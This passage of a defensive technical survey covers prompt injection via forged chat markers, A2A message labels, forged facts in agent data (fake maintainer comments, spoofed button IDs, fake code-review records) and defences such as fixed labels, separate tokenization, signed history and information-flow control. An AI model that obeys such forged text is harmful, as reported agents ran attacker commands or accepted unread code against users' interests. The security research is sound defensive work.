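Edelman and colleagues reply that imitation markers still work on recent models if the attacker uses them well. This conflicts with Zhan and colleagues' finding less than it seems to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Zhan and colleagues measured how much a real special token adds to a short, fixed forgery that closed the tool message and opened a system message. Edelman and colleagues forged a complete exchange, using only imitation markers, and compared it with a real user's request.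 They also tested mostly closed commercial models, whereas Zhan and colleagues needed open ones so that they could control the tokens. Testing both forgeries on the same models would show how much of the difference comes from the attacker's skill. Zhan and colleagues have some evidence that skill matters: when they searched more than a hundred spellings of the markers for each model, the success rate on Llama-3.1 without special tokens rose to 92.2%, compared with 52.8% for the best of six spellings chosen in advance.

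The distinction also affects how to read ChatInject's results. According to Zhan and colleagues, vLLM, a common program for running open models, turns a marker in a tool result into the real special token. If that happened in Chang and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded partly because of a weakness that a server can remove. Chang and colleagues also tested a variant with look-alike characters, which can't become special tokens. Zhan and colleagues report that this variant lowered success on Qwen3 from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate that Chang and colleagues give for the plain instruction.

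Deng and colleagues had earlier found that splitting the markers made no difference on Qwen3-8B. The probability that the model would choose the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues split the markers in the same way, and the attack success rate on that model fell by 54 percentage points. They attribute the earlier result to the measure used, which was already at its maximum and so couldn't show the effect.

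Position may be another cue. When Ye and colleagues probed for the system role, its probability fell steadily as text got further from the start of the conversation, and inserting system markers had no effect. According to Edelman and colleagues, *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied these features in controlled conflicts between instructions and also found that different open models follow different cues. A defence that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again on another.

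### Written labels on messages between agents

Because model APIs have few roles, developers often add a written label, such as a line warning that the text below comes from outside. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, tested such labels on messages sent through A2A, a protocol for communication between agents.

The attacking agent had a valid credential for contacting its target. It asked the target to install and then run a new tool that would send a secret file back to the attacker. Han compared a weak label, which showed only that the message had come through A2A, with a strong label, which named the sending agent and marked the message as untrusted. A statement in the system prompt reinforced the strong label. In half of the runs, the attacker's message also began with a forged header stating that the local user had delivered the message directly. This header did not change the target's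 own label.

Han ran every combination of label and header 20 times with each of five Chinese models on each of three agent programs, for 1,200 runs in all. A run counted as a breach unless the model refused, even if the agent's permission system later stopped the attack. Han measured unlabelled messages separately on two of the programs. Each figure in the table covers 100 runs.

| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Weak label, forged header | Strong label | Strong label, forged header |
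|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| Hermes | not tested | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |

Without a forged header, the strong label reduced breaches by 56 percentage points on OpenClaw and 61 on Claude Code. The forged header undid much of the reduction on Claude Code, raising breaches from 13% to 52%, about the same as with the weak label. It also raised breaches on Hermes, but made no significant difference on OpenClaw under the strong label. The three programs arrange the model's input differently and have different permission systems, so Han can't say which difference mattered.

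The models differed just as much. With the strong label and no forged header, two of the five never complied, while kimi-k2.7-code complied in 61.7% of runs. With the forged header, its rate rose to 95.0%.

The size of the strong label's benefit is less certain than its direction, because Han ran the unlabelled and labelled tests on different days, and results can change over time. The same unlabelled attack stole the file from OpenClaw in 35% of runs in an earlier study and 73% in this one, perhaps because the model providers had changed something. To check for this, Han mixed 120 unlabelled and weakly labelled runs within a single day. The unlabelled messages again did worst, but the check didn't include the strong label. All the tests used one attack and one forged header that never adapted to the defence, so a persistent attacker could succeed more often.

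Han found an even larger effect from the agent's memory. On Claude Code with the model deepseek-v4-pro and the strong label, 10% of 20 runs were breaches. This rose to 80% when the memory held a record of the same type of task succeeding, and fell to zero when it held a record of failure. The memory entries had no source label. In Han's earlier work, the model refused every attack once the memory entry recording a success was labelled as untrusted. This suggests that labelling messages isn't enough if the agent later reads its own notes without labels.

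### Forged facts

An attacker can also cause harm without giving the model any instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that forge facts the model relies on, such as who wrote a comment. Suppose a customer asks a help-desk assistant what the printer maker's staff recommend on the forum. A stranger could write a post containing text that looks like the end of that post and the start of another, with a staff member's name above it. The model would then do what the customer asked, but present the stranger's advice as the staff's.

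The label "web page" is correct for the whole page, but it covers both the author names, which the forum's software supplies, and the posts, which anyone can write. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data, and A the text that the attacker adds to U. In ordinary prompt injection, the model responds as if A belonged to I. In agent data injection, it responds as if A belonged to T:

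LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U).

The forgery depends on punctuation. A program that parses JSON treats an escaped quotation mark in a comment as part of the comment, but a model has no such fixed rule and may read the mark as the end of the field. The Hacker News reports that curly quotation marks and dollar signs also worked. Escaping would have prevented the LangChain fault because ordinary code read the data, but it gives much less protection when a model reads the data.

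#### Attacks on released tools

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on products that were publicly available at the time. Web agents give the model a simplified list of the elements on a page, each with an ID. The researchers wrote a product review that looked like a list entry for a "Read More" button but had the ID of the real "Buy Now" button. A model that tried to read more reviews would order the product instead. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, an open-source agent. The researchers could predict the ID because these tools number the elements in order.

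In another experiment, a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, was written to look as if a project maintainer had posted a fix. When a user asked for the maintainer's fix, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI chose the attacker's command instead. In another attack on the same three tools, the description of a proposed code change contained a fake record of the agent inspecting the code. The agents treated the inspection as done and moved to accept malicious code they had never read.

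The tools asked the user for approval, but this did little to help. Claude in Chrome said it wanted to click something but didn't name the element. The coding agents explained their reasoning, which was sensible but relied on the forged facts.

In separate tests on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the forgery succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of attempts with JSON and in 33.3–100% with web-page data. Choi and colleagues also tested defences designed for agents. Instructions hidden in data got past them at most 0.7% of the time, while forged facts succeeded in up to 50% of attempts. Many of these defences look for text that reads like an instruction or for actions that don't fit the user's request. A forged author line can pass both checks because it contains no instruction and the user wanted a fix applied.

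The attacker has to know how the agent formats data for its model. Anyone can read this format in the code of open-source tools, and the researchers used jailbreaks, with varying effort, to get the models in closed tools to reveal it. The Hacker News found no public reports of real attacks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attack was valid, but the researchers knew of no released or planned fix when the article appeared.

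The web attack failed on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, because the browser gives page elements random IDs. When the researchers similarly added a short random tag to field names in other data, attack success fell only from about 49% to 29%. Random IDs probably work better because the web agent's own code looks up the ID in a table when the agent clicks, so a wrong guess matches no element. With field names, the model has to detect that the tag is missing, and it often fails to.

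### What a correct label achieves when only the model reads it

When trusted code sets the label, it ignores everything the attacker can alter, so the forum page can only be labeled "web page". A model infers the source partly from the role and its special tokens, but also from the style, layout and claims of the text, which the attacker writes. The attacker can therefore make the model attribute the text to sources that the code would never assign to it, possibly including "user".

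A correct label still makes an attack less likely to work. Han's strong labels prevented most breaches by an attacker who didn't forge anything, and they added just a few lines of text. Such labels are worth using when a mistake would do little harm, for example if the worst outcome is a strange answer about a printer.

It is not enough when an attacker can try again. If a model complies with 10% of attempts, as deepseek-v4-pro did on Claude Code under the strong label, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

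1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The 10% rate comes from two breaches in 20 runs, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. An agent that remembered its earlier refusals might resist longer, as Han's memory test suggests. But an attacker who gets into the help desk's forum can post on many pages, and each new customer's conversation may start without memory of the last.

The shop therefore needs code that reads the label and can block a refund whatever the model concludes. If the stored label is correct, this works even when a forgery has misled the model. For example, if a forum post convinces the assistant that the customer has asked for her money back, the application still has the post's text labeled "web page".

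## Engineering patterns for setting and protecting labels

When code blocks a refund because the request came from a forum page, it relies on the label stored with that page's text. The label must be correct when the text arrives and stay correct while the application stores, copies and reassembles the conversation. The code samples in this section are simplified Python for the help desk.

### One handler per channel, with the label fixed in code

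In a vulnerable version of the chat window's handler, the browser supplies the source label together with the customer's message:

```python
def handle_chat(request):
    body = request.json()
    label = body.get("source", "system")
    save_message(body["conversation_id"], label, body["text"])
```

A customer who sets "source" to "system" gets the developer's label. So does one who deletes the field, because the code falls back on "system". The corrected version never looks for a label in the request:

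```python
class ChatRequest(StrictSchema):     # rejects unknown fields
    conversation_id: str
    text: str

def handle_chat(request):
    customer = verify_login(request)
    body = ChatRequest.parse(request.json())
    conversation = find_conversation(body.conversation_id, customer)
    save_message(conversation, Source.USER_INTERFACE, body.text)
```

The handlers for the delivery company's API and for fetched pages have the same form, but each sets its own constant label. Only the function that loads the developer's own files writes "system". The developer can enforce this separation by giving each handler one of Hardy's capabilities.

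The schema has no "source" field, and a request that includes one gets an error. Many validation libraries silently drop unknown fields by default. Dropping the field would protect this handler equally well, but returning an error also creates a log entry when someone tries to set the label. Rejecting the request also keeps the field from reaching any later code that forwards the whole request body.

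This pattern stops clients from setting labels. It does not protect against hostile text that a customer pastes in, or against code that later copies a forum page into a trusted message. It also depends on how the handler verifies the sender. OpenClaw's gateway reserved certain source fields for one bridge program, but it recognised that program by details the client declared about itself when it connected. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41299* (2026), any authenticated operator client could pose as the bridge and fill in the reserved fields. GCVE's *GHSA-6xg4-82hv-cp6f* (2026) describes the fix, which requires a verified permission instead.

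Code can also verify the wrong fact about a sender. GitLab's *GHSA-chm2-m3w2-wcxm* (2026) concerns OpenClaw's list of approved senders on Google Chat, which matched people by email address as well as by permanent account ID. An email address can be reassigned to another person, so the help desk should identify its staff by account ID alone.

### Message lists that arrive with roles

Published sample code often accepts a list of messages with roles from the browser. The roles label each message's source, but less visibly than a field called "source", which a reviewer would probably notice. The handler in Vercel's *AI SDK 5 Beta*, a guide to a popular toolkit for LLM applications, reads the whole message list from the request body, converts its format and passes it to the model. TanStack's *Migration from Vercel AI SDK* describes a competing toolkit whose chat function takes the client's messages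 "as they are". In a tutorial by Merit Systems, the server even reads the system prompt from the request body, which is meant to make applications more flexible.

Vercel has since made its toolkit stricter about system messages. Aikido (2026), a security company's advisory, reports that versions up to 6.0.169 silently accepted system messages in the lists that applications passed in, so a developer who forwarded a visitor's list let that visitor write system messages in the developer's role. By default, version 6.0.170 logs a warning about such messages but still processes the request, though developers can choose to reject them. According to Vercel's *ai@6.0.188*, the toolkit's agent class rejects system messages unless the developer allows them.

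Developers shouldn't rely on the model provider's API to reject forged system messages. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a Bedrock feature that allows system messages in the message list, where previously they had to go in a separate parameter. A forged system message may also avoid filtering. F5's *Module 7*, a training guide for a gateway product, describes an injection filter that skips system messages by default.

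A handler that rejects only the system role still lets users forge assistant messages. The corrected handler prevents forged system and assistant messages because it accepts a single string of text, with no role field. When the application assembles the prompt, it uses a fixed table to convert each stored label into a role.

### A closed set of labels

If labels are free text, a spelling mistake or a missing value can produce a label that no rule covers. The help desk can define every valid label in one place and add a fifth, "unknown", for everything else:

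```python
class Source(Enum):
    SYSTEM = "system"
    USER_INTERFACE = "user interface"
    API = "API"
    WEB_PAGE = "web page"
    UNKNOWN = "unknown"

def read_label(stored_value):
    try:
        return Source(stored_value)
    except ValueError:
        return Source.UNKNOWN
```

The filter runs all its detectors on "unknown" text at the strictest threshold, and the text carries no authority in the prompt. A default of "web page" would be slightly less safe, because a product may skip some of its customer checks for web pages. With "unknown" as the default, a forgotten setting like the one in OpenClaw's scheduled jobs would have made the agent too suspicious of its own output, a fault that users notice and report.

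The default covers missing and misspelt labels only. A developer who writes Source.SYSTEM in the wrong handler gets exactly what she wrote.

### Letting the sender lower trust

A field with no value for higher trust lets the delivery company report that an order's note came from someone else:

```python
class OrderRecord(StrictSchema):
    order_id: str
    note: str
    note_by_third_party: bool

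def handle_order(request):
    verify_partner_key(request)
    record = OrderRecord.parse(request.json())
    if record.note_by_third_party:
        label = Source.UNKNOWN
    else:
        label = Source.API
    save_note(record.order_id, label, record.note)
```

The highest label the record can get is "API", whatever the sender writes. With a yes-or-no question, the shop also doesn't have to rank its delivery company against its customers, as the general formula min(c(h), r) would require. If the company answers falsely or doesn't know, the note keeps the "API" label, so the shop's checks for "API" should be strict enough for a stranger's words.

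### Outside text in trusted messages

A developer may want the standing instructions to mention something the customer has chosen, such as her printer model. If the code inserts her text directly, she can write instructions where the model name should be. OpenClaw's hook names had this fault. GitHub's documentation for CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for security faults, recommends two fixes in *System prompt injection*. The developer can put the value in a user message, or check it against a fixed list of permitted values before it enters the system prompt:

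```python
if model not in {"LX-200", "LX-300", "LX-410"}:
    raise InvalidRequest
instructions = BASE_INSTRUCTIONS + " The customer owns a " + model
```

The same rule applies to tool descriptions, which the model also treats as the developer's words. A fixed list works for printer models, but names, addresses and anything else with too many possible values to list have to stay in a less trusted message.

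### Reserved keys and markers

Escaping would have prevented LangChain's "lc" fault, but it works only if every function that saves data does it. A stored format can avoid the need for escaping by putting the application's tag in a position that outside data never reaches:

```python
def pack(value):
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        return ["dict", [[k, pack(v)] for k, v in value.items()]]
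    if isinstance(value, list):
        return ["list", [pack(v) for v in value]]
    return ["plain", value]
```

Trusted code writes the first element of every list that this function returns, and the loading code checks only that element to determine what kind of value follows. A key named "lc" in an order record becomes an ordinary string inside a pair. The protection ends if another program writes to the same storage in a different format, and it doesn't extend to a model that reads the stored text.

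Markers inside free text are harder to handle because the text has no separate positions. One option is to reject text that contains them. In the support forum thread *Disallowed special token found*, a user named krzysztop described how a coding assistant refused files from a project that teaches how LLMs work because they contained chat template markers. Someone replied that the refusal was by design, to prevent prompt injection. Such a rule would seldom cause problems for a printer shop, but it would make a help desk for programmers turn away honest customers.

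Another option is to remove the markers and keep the rest of the text. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, the agent removes the common markers of six model families from fetched pages, emails and file contents. The list of markers needs updating whenever someone releases a model with new ones, and OpenClaw has settings that switch the protection off for some automated inputs. Deleting a marker can also create a new one. For example, deleting "END" once from "ENENDD" leaves "END". Replacing the marker with a visible placeholder avoids this because the placeholder keeps the two halves apart.

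### Tokenizing content separately

Removing markers is a workaround for software that might turn typed characters into real special tokens. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned about such software in August 2024, saying that looking for special tokens in input text leads "to footguns at best and LLM security vulnerabilities at worst" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*).

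The remedy is to insert the special tokens by number and encode all other text as ordinary characters. Mistral AI, a French model developer, changed its own format in this way. Its first tokenizer wrote the instruction markers as text, so a user could type them. In later versions, as Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* explains, the code adds reserved numbers around text that it has encoded on its own. For the help desk, with a model whose messages start with a role name, the function would look like this:

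```python
def encode_message(role, content):
    return ([OPEN_ID] + encode_plain(role) + [HEADER_END_ID]
            + encode_plain(content) + [CLOSE_ID])

def encode_plain(text):
    return tokenizer.encode(text, add_special_tokens=False,
                            split_special_tokens=True)
```

Hugging Face added the split_special_tokens option to its widely used Transformers library in August 2023. Using the tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi-3 model, Willison shows that the option turns the typed characters of the assistant marker into six ordinary tokens instead of the single reserved token 32001. The option is still off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*.

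Switching the option on for a whole application may not work, because chat software commonly writes the complete conversation, including the template's genuine markers, as one string before tokenizing it. The option would then break up the genuine markers along with the forged ones. Willison suggested using the library's chat template function instead, but wanted confirmation that it handles typed markers correctly. *Token Injection*, a Black Hat security conference talk by Ding, Xu and colleagues, reported that roughly 0% of open models have the protection turned on, and that the programs that serve models fail to start when someone turns it on.

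Other libraries have different defaults. OpenAI's tiktoken raises an error when it finds a special token's characters in ordinary text, so a user's message could make an application fail if it doesn't handle the error. PyTorch's torchtune, a library for training models, turns this check off and treats the characters as plain text.

Forged special tokens can also crash a server. Ding and colleagues sent the program vLLM text containing the placeholder for an attached video, but attached no video. vLLM counted the placeholder, tried to look up the missing video's size and crashed after a single request. One server often handles many customers, and a crash cuts off all of them. By the time Ding and colleagues gave their talk, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and vLLM's developers had fixed the fault. Four other projects had not replied, and another said it wasn't a vulnerability.

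Separate encoding guarantees that outside text contains no real special tokens, but Edelman and colleagues showed that imitation markers made of ordinary tokens still mislead many models. A developer who uses a hosted API can't see how the provider encodes text and has to rely on the provider. NVIDIA also points out that tokenizer files are easily edited plain text, so someone with enough access to the server could change which characters map to which token. The attacker in the help-desk example has no such access, but a developer who downloads a tokenizer should check that the file is the one its maker published.

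### Random delimiters

When text from different sources has to share one message, the application can enclose the outside part in tags with a fresh random suffix:

```python
suffix = secrets.token_hex(16)
block = f"<page-{suffix}>\n{page_text}\n</page-{suffix}>"
```

A tag suffix of sixteen random bytes has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the author of a forum page can't guess the closing tag. If ordinary code reads the tags, as in Bedrock's filter, that is enough to keep the author's text inside the block.

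A closing tag with the wrong suffix may still fool a model, and so may text that ignores the tags altogether. The model may also reveal the suffix. AWS's *Best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks* recommends putting an application's instructions inside tags that contain random characters and telling the model to follow only those instructions. AWS warns that a model which uses tags in its answer may include the random characters. A user who sees them can write her own tagged instructions, which may work better than an untagged attack because the model has been told to trust the tags. AWS reduced this risk by putting all instructions in a single pair of tags whose name consists only of the random characters. In its tests on one application, a Claude model then stopped revealing them.

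AWS uses one suffix for a whole session here, so a leaked suffix stays useful to an attacker longer than one of Bedrock's per-request suffixes would. Even a secret suffix gives weak protection when only the model reads it, as Choi and colleagues found with random tags on field names.

### Conversation history

The corrected chat handler takes only the newest message and a conversation ID. The server loads earlier turns from its own database, where trusted code recorded each role, so the customer doesn't send those turns and can't alter them. The handler must check that the conversation belongs to her, as find_conversation does in the example. Otherwise, she could add messages to another customer's conversation by sending its ID. This design requires the shop to store and protect everyone's conversations and to have rules about when to delete them.

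A service that prefers not to store conversations can let the client keep them and sign each turn. Promptfoo's *Context Compliance Attack Plugin*, documentation for a tool that tests LLM applications, recommends server storage and signatures as defences, much as Russinovich and Salem did. The usual tool is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce the right tag for a new or altered message. The help desk's server could compute and check tags as follows:

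```python
def make_tag(conversation_id, turn, role, content):
    data = json.dumps([conversation_id, turn, role, content])
    return hmac.new(KEY, data.encode(), "sha256").hexdigest()

def verify(conversation_id, history):
    for turn, message in enumerate(history, start=1):
        expected = make_tag(conversation_id, turn,
                            message.role, message.content)
        if not hmac.compare_digest(expected, message.tag):
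            raise InvalidHistory
```

The code stores the four fields as a JSON list to keep their boundaries clear. If it just joined them, turn 12 of conversation 1 and turn 2 of conversation 11 would both begin with "112", and one tag could match both. The turn number comes from a message's position in the message list, so removing a turn from the middle causes an error if a customer tries it.

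Each field stops a different attack:

| Field | Attack it stops | What a customer could do if the MAC left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Content | forgery | change the assistant's refusal into an approval and keep the old tag |
| Role | forgery | type "Your refund is approved" and relabel her own message as the assistant's |
| Turn number | reordering, and replay within a conversation | move the assistant's "Yes, go ahead" to follow a different question |
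| Conversation ID | replay from another conversation | copy an approval from last year's order into this year's conversation |

If several sources share a role, the MAC should cover the source label as well. Otherwise a customer could swap the labels of two tool messages, one from the delivery company and one from the forum.

#### What the four fields miss

A stateless server can't detect when a customer continues the same conversation twice. Suppose that in turn 5 she asks whether she may return a spare cable, and the assistant agrees in turn 6. She then goes back to turn 4 and asks for a $400 refund without staff approval, and the assistant refuses. She has two signed versions of turns 5 and 6. If she combines the refund request with the answer about the cable, every tag is valid and the assistant appears to have approved the refund.

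The server can prevent this by including the previous turn's tag in each new one. For conversation c, turn n, role rₙ and content xₙ, with the key K, the tag becomes

tₙ = MAC_K(c, n, rₙ, xₙ, tₙ₋₁),

where t₀ is a fixed starting value. The tag on the answer about the cable now depends on the question about the cable, so verification fails after any other question.

She can still delete the latest turns and try again from an earlier point, because the shortened history was once the complete one and its tag is still valid. To detect this, the server has to remember the newest tag of each conversation, which takes 32 bytes. Detection is useful if the shop limits retries, for example by sending a customer to staff after three refused refunds, but it gains the shop little if she can open a new chat whenever she likes.

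For the help desk, server storage is simpler. The shop already keeps order records and probably wants to keep its conversations to handle complaints. Signing suits a service that has promised not to retain conversations, but it requires more care with keys, since anyone who obtains the key can forge any turn.

#### What a valid tag proves

A valid tag shows that code with the key recorded this content under this role at this point in the conversation. It doesn't show that the content is safe or who originally wrote it. When the assistant fetches a forum page with a hidden instruction, the server signs the page as a tool message, and the tag passes verification every time the client returns the message. If the instruction leads the model to promise a refund, the server signs the promise too. If the server signed whatever roles the browser sent, forged turns would also get valid tags.

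A MAC also can't prove to outsiders who wrote a message, because anyone who can check a tag has the key and could have made the tag. A dispute over what the assistant promised calls for digital signatures, which use a private key for signing and a public key for checking. *VCT* (2026) describes a system in which users and the model's server have signing keys and a third party can verify a conversation. The system combines the hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the turns into one value, the Merkle root, and signs it. Someone who shares part of a conversation can then show that it belongs to the signed whole. The help desk doesn't need this to protect its own labels, because the same server writes and reads the history.

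### Metadata envelopes

An envelope is a block of facts about a message, such as its channel and sender, that the application adds for the model to read. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes one at a healthcare technology company that runs nine OpenClaw agents. The framework adds the envelope to each incoming message, and the model has instructions to trust only the envelope about where the message came from. Display names, quoted messages, chat history and tool output go into separate blocks marked as untrusted. Five written rules reinforce this, including one to ignore anything in user text that looks like metadata.

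The design responds to the incident in which an agent accepted a researcher as its owner because of her display name. In the help desk, the chat handler could create a similar block from facts it has verified:

```python
envelope = {"channel": "chat window",
            "customer_id": customer.id,
            "is_staff": customer.is_staff}
```

Maiti calls the envelopes "cryptographically structured" and says that agents use them to verify who sent a message, but he mentions no key, MAC, signature or verification step. The format he names, openclaw.inbound_meta.v1, is OpenClaw's own. The programmer nazim (2026), in *Research*, reproduced a complete envelope of that version from OpenClaw's source code. It has no signature, only six plain fields: the format's name, a chat ID, the chat type and three that identify the channel. The only cryptographic step in nazim's notes is optional, and it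 replaces the owner's ID with a code to keep the ID out of the prompt. Unless the healthcare company added something that Maiti leaves out, the envelope has no cryptographic protection.

Maiti and nazim's notes also differ on where the sender's identity and the timestamp appear. Maiti lists both among the envelope's contents, while nazim's notes show them in a block marked "untrusted metadata", which the application puts at the start of the user's message. OpenClaw's published code confirms that these blocks are plain text in the same message as the user's own words. In a private Telegram chat, the trusted chat ID contains the sender's number, so the model can still identify the sender. In a group, the model would have to identify the sender from a block it has been told not to trust.

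The trusted envelope is protected by its place in the system message, where outsiders can't write. This is reasonable as long as no outside text enters the envelope. A comment in OpenClaw's code tells programmers to keep out anything an attacker might control, such as sender names and group subjects. Yet *Discord*, a change to the same code, added the channel's topic to the envelope as trusted metadata. People with the right permissions on a Discord server can edit a topic, so they could have written text into a block that the model treats as authoritative. The second version of the envelope drops that field.

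*Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes labeling each part of the prompt with a type (instructions, content or data) and a trust rating, then cryptographically signing the labels and text together. If the check fails for any part, the application rejects the whole prompt. Signing would help the shop if its envelopes passed through a queue or database that other programs could write to. It adds little when one program creates the envelope and puts it straight into the prompt, because an attacker has no chance to change it in between.

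A signature also can't ensure that a model takes the envelope into account. Maiti calls the envelopes and written rules the most brittle of his four layers of defence, because they work only if the model follows instructions. He writes that, in testing, marking content as untrusted made agents less likely to follow injected instructions, but he gives no figures. His measured results from the 90-day deployment concern exposed API keys and file permissions.

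### Tests for label integrity

A model can refuse a forged request for its own reasons, so a team that only reads the replies may miss a false label. The tests should inspect the stored label or the assembled message list. For the chat handler, the property to test is that no request body can produce a label above that of a user. A property-based testing library generates many request bodies and checks each result:

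```python
names = sampled_from(["source", "role", "label", "messages",
                      "system", "metadata"])
values = sampled_from(["system", "developer", None]) | any_json

@given(extra=dictionaries(names, values), text=any_text)
def test_body_cannot_raise_label(extra, text):
    body = {**extra, "conversation_id": TEST_ID, "text": text}
    post("/chat", body, login=TEST_CUSTOMER)
    for message in saved_by_last_request():
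        assert message.label in {Source.USER_INTERFACE,
                                 Source.UNKNOWN}
```

The test needs a list of likely field names because random letters would almost never spell "source". Some of the generated bodies have no extra fields, so the handler accepts them and the test has labels to check. The team should also run the test once against the vulnerable handler to confirm that it fails there. A few hundred examples can't prove the property. This version also varies only the body, so headers and URL parameters need the same kind of test.

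This test wouldn't find code that labels messages as trusted by default. To find this fault, the team can place a different unique phrase in every outside source, such as an order note, a forum page, a file name and the output of a background job, then run the application and search the assembled messages. None of the phrases should appear in a developer or system message. The search misses text that a model has paraphrased, so the application also needs to label text derived from outside sources.

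OpenClaw's *fix (auto-reply): expose inbound message identifiers in trusted metadata* includes a narrower check of this kind. It names a group chat "ops-room" and confirms that the name appears in the untrusted block. Such a check covers only the fields its author thought of. A stronger version would fill every field that outsiders can edit and confirm that none of the text reaches the trusted envelope.

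To test tokenization, the team can put the characters of each special token into a customer's message, assemble the prompt and count the real special tokens. The count should be the same as for a harmless message. The team should run this test on the server that runs the model, since a correct function in the application doesn't help if the server tokenizes the text again. For signed history, the team can test each field in the table. Changing the content, role, position or conversation ID should cause an error, as should joining two continuations of one conversation.

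Static analysis examines code without running it. GitHub's CodeQL query follows data from a web request through a JavaScript program and reports when that data reaches a system prompt or a tool description. GitHub rates the query's precision as high, meaning most of its reports should identify real faults. The query may miss customer reviews, because they enter the database through one request and reach the prompt during another.

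Promptfoo's plugin tries the Context Compliance Attack on the running application. The application passes if the model refuses or says that the history looks manipulated. A server that accepts every forged role could therefore pass with a cautious model and fail after the developers switch to another. They can detect this problem by also checking that the server rejects the forged assistant turn in each test conversation before any model sees it.

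## Tests of systems that enforce labels outside the text

An entry handler labels incoming text, but the help desk's assistant then writes new text, such as a summary of the forum page or a tool call that orders a part. Code needs a label on that tool call to decide whether to allow the order, but the call has not passed through an entry handler.

### Which label a summary gets

The cautious rule, used in MITRE's low-water mark policy, gives an output the lowest integrity level among its inputs. *APPA* (2026), a design for controlling information flow in agents, applies this rule to the whole conversation by keeping one integrity level that new text can lower but never raise.

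Suppose staff and the developer have level 3, customers have level 2, and forum pages have level 1. The assistant may order a part on a customer's account only while the conversation is at level 2 or above.

| Step | New text | Level of the text | Level of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | developer's standing instructions | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | customer's question about an error code | 2 | 2 |
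| 3 | forum page | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | assistant's summary of the page | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | customer's request to order a cable | 2 | 1 |

The code refuses the order, although the page was unrelated to the cable. If the assistant saves its summary to memory, every later conversation that reads the summary also drops to level 1.

Long tasks make this worse. If each tool call has a 20% chance of returning untrusted text, only about 11% of conversations (0.8¹⁰) are still above the lowest level after ten calls.

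A developer can limit this label creep by giving the fetching tool and the ordering tool to separate agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested such choices in a simulator, varying the number and kinds of agents and how they were connected. The network's layout strongly predicted how much usefulness the system lost because of the labels, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in absolute value, and the allocation of tools also mattered. No layout fully prevented the loss, so a useful agent needs a safe way to drop or raise labels.

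### Leaving out inputs that the answer did not need

Siddiqui and colleagues look for documents that the model could have done without. The model first answers with all the documents, C. The application then measures how well the model predicts that same answer from only the more trusted documents, C′. Write U for this measure, which is higher when the model finds the answer less surprising. The application accepts the smaller set if

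U(C) − U(C′) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. Finally, the model answers again from C′ alone, and the application uses the new answer with the better label.

The last step keeps the label from being too high, even after a wrong guess about which documents mattered, because the new answer can't repeat anything from a document that the model didn't receive. A wrong guess can still make the answer worse, and an attacker can still add distracting text that prevents the application from finding a better label.

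The researchers wrote 40 agent conversations, 20 of which allowed a better label. The method found it in 17 of the 20 with a small Llama-2 model and in 19 with a larger one. In a test with news articles, the cautious rule was needlessly strict for 647 of 3,465 questions. The method improved the label for 39–57% of those, depending on the model and on how the test retrieved articles. The paper claims an improvement in at least half of the cases on every dataset, but the news results do not fully support this. In 19–30% of the improved news cases, the method also left out an article that the original answer needed.

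The method needs enough trusted text to answer the question, as well as correct input labels. At the help desk, it could drop the forum page when the shop's own manual also explains the error code. If only the forum explains it, the answer stays at level 1. Each search also takes extra model calls. The number is small with two labels, but it can grow exponentially with the number of documents if every document has its own label.

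*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into a tool call and keeps only their labels. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the label creep, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. Almost all the calls that carried out an attack kept the label of the text that caused them, and an integrity policy stopped every attack call. This is a good result for the attacks tested, but it depends on the estimate being right. *APPA* warns that a relabelling step that returns too high a label can let an action pass a check it should have failed, so it also caps how far each such step may raise a label.

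### Systems that check actions in code

CaMeL, FIDES, AGATE and the provenance gates proposed by Maloyan and Namiot all check the model's decisions before they take effect. They differ in how they connect an action to the text that influenced it.

| System | What sets the labels | What the system checks before an action | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | an interpreter that tracks the source of each value | whether a policy permits those sources in this tool call | attacks in AgentDojo |
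| FIDES | a planner that tracks labels through the task | whether the labels satisfy the policy for the tool call | attacks in AgentDojo |
| AGATE | adapters that register where content came from | who authorised the action, and whether it carries text from a forbidden source | runs with simulated business tools |
| Provenance gates | the handler for incoming messages | whether every contributing source is trusted, or the owner approved this exact action | a theorem and 42 software tests |

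#### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits the work between two models. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan, while a quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. The plan is a program, and the interpreter that runs it tracks where each value came from.

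For the help desk, the program might fetch the forum page, have the quarantined model extract a part number, and order that part. An instruction in the page to send out the order history would have no effect, because the program contains no such step. The page could still supply the wrong part number. The interpreter records that the number came from a web page, so a policy could require the customer to confirm it before the program places the order.

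That second protection depends on someone writing the policy. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that CaMeL without policies still separates the two models but does not check data flow. The page's content could then still determine which part is chosen, although it could not add a step.

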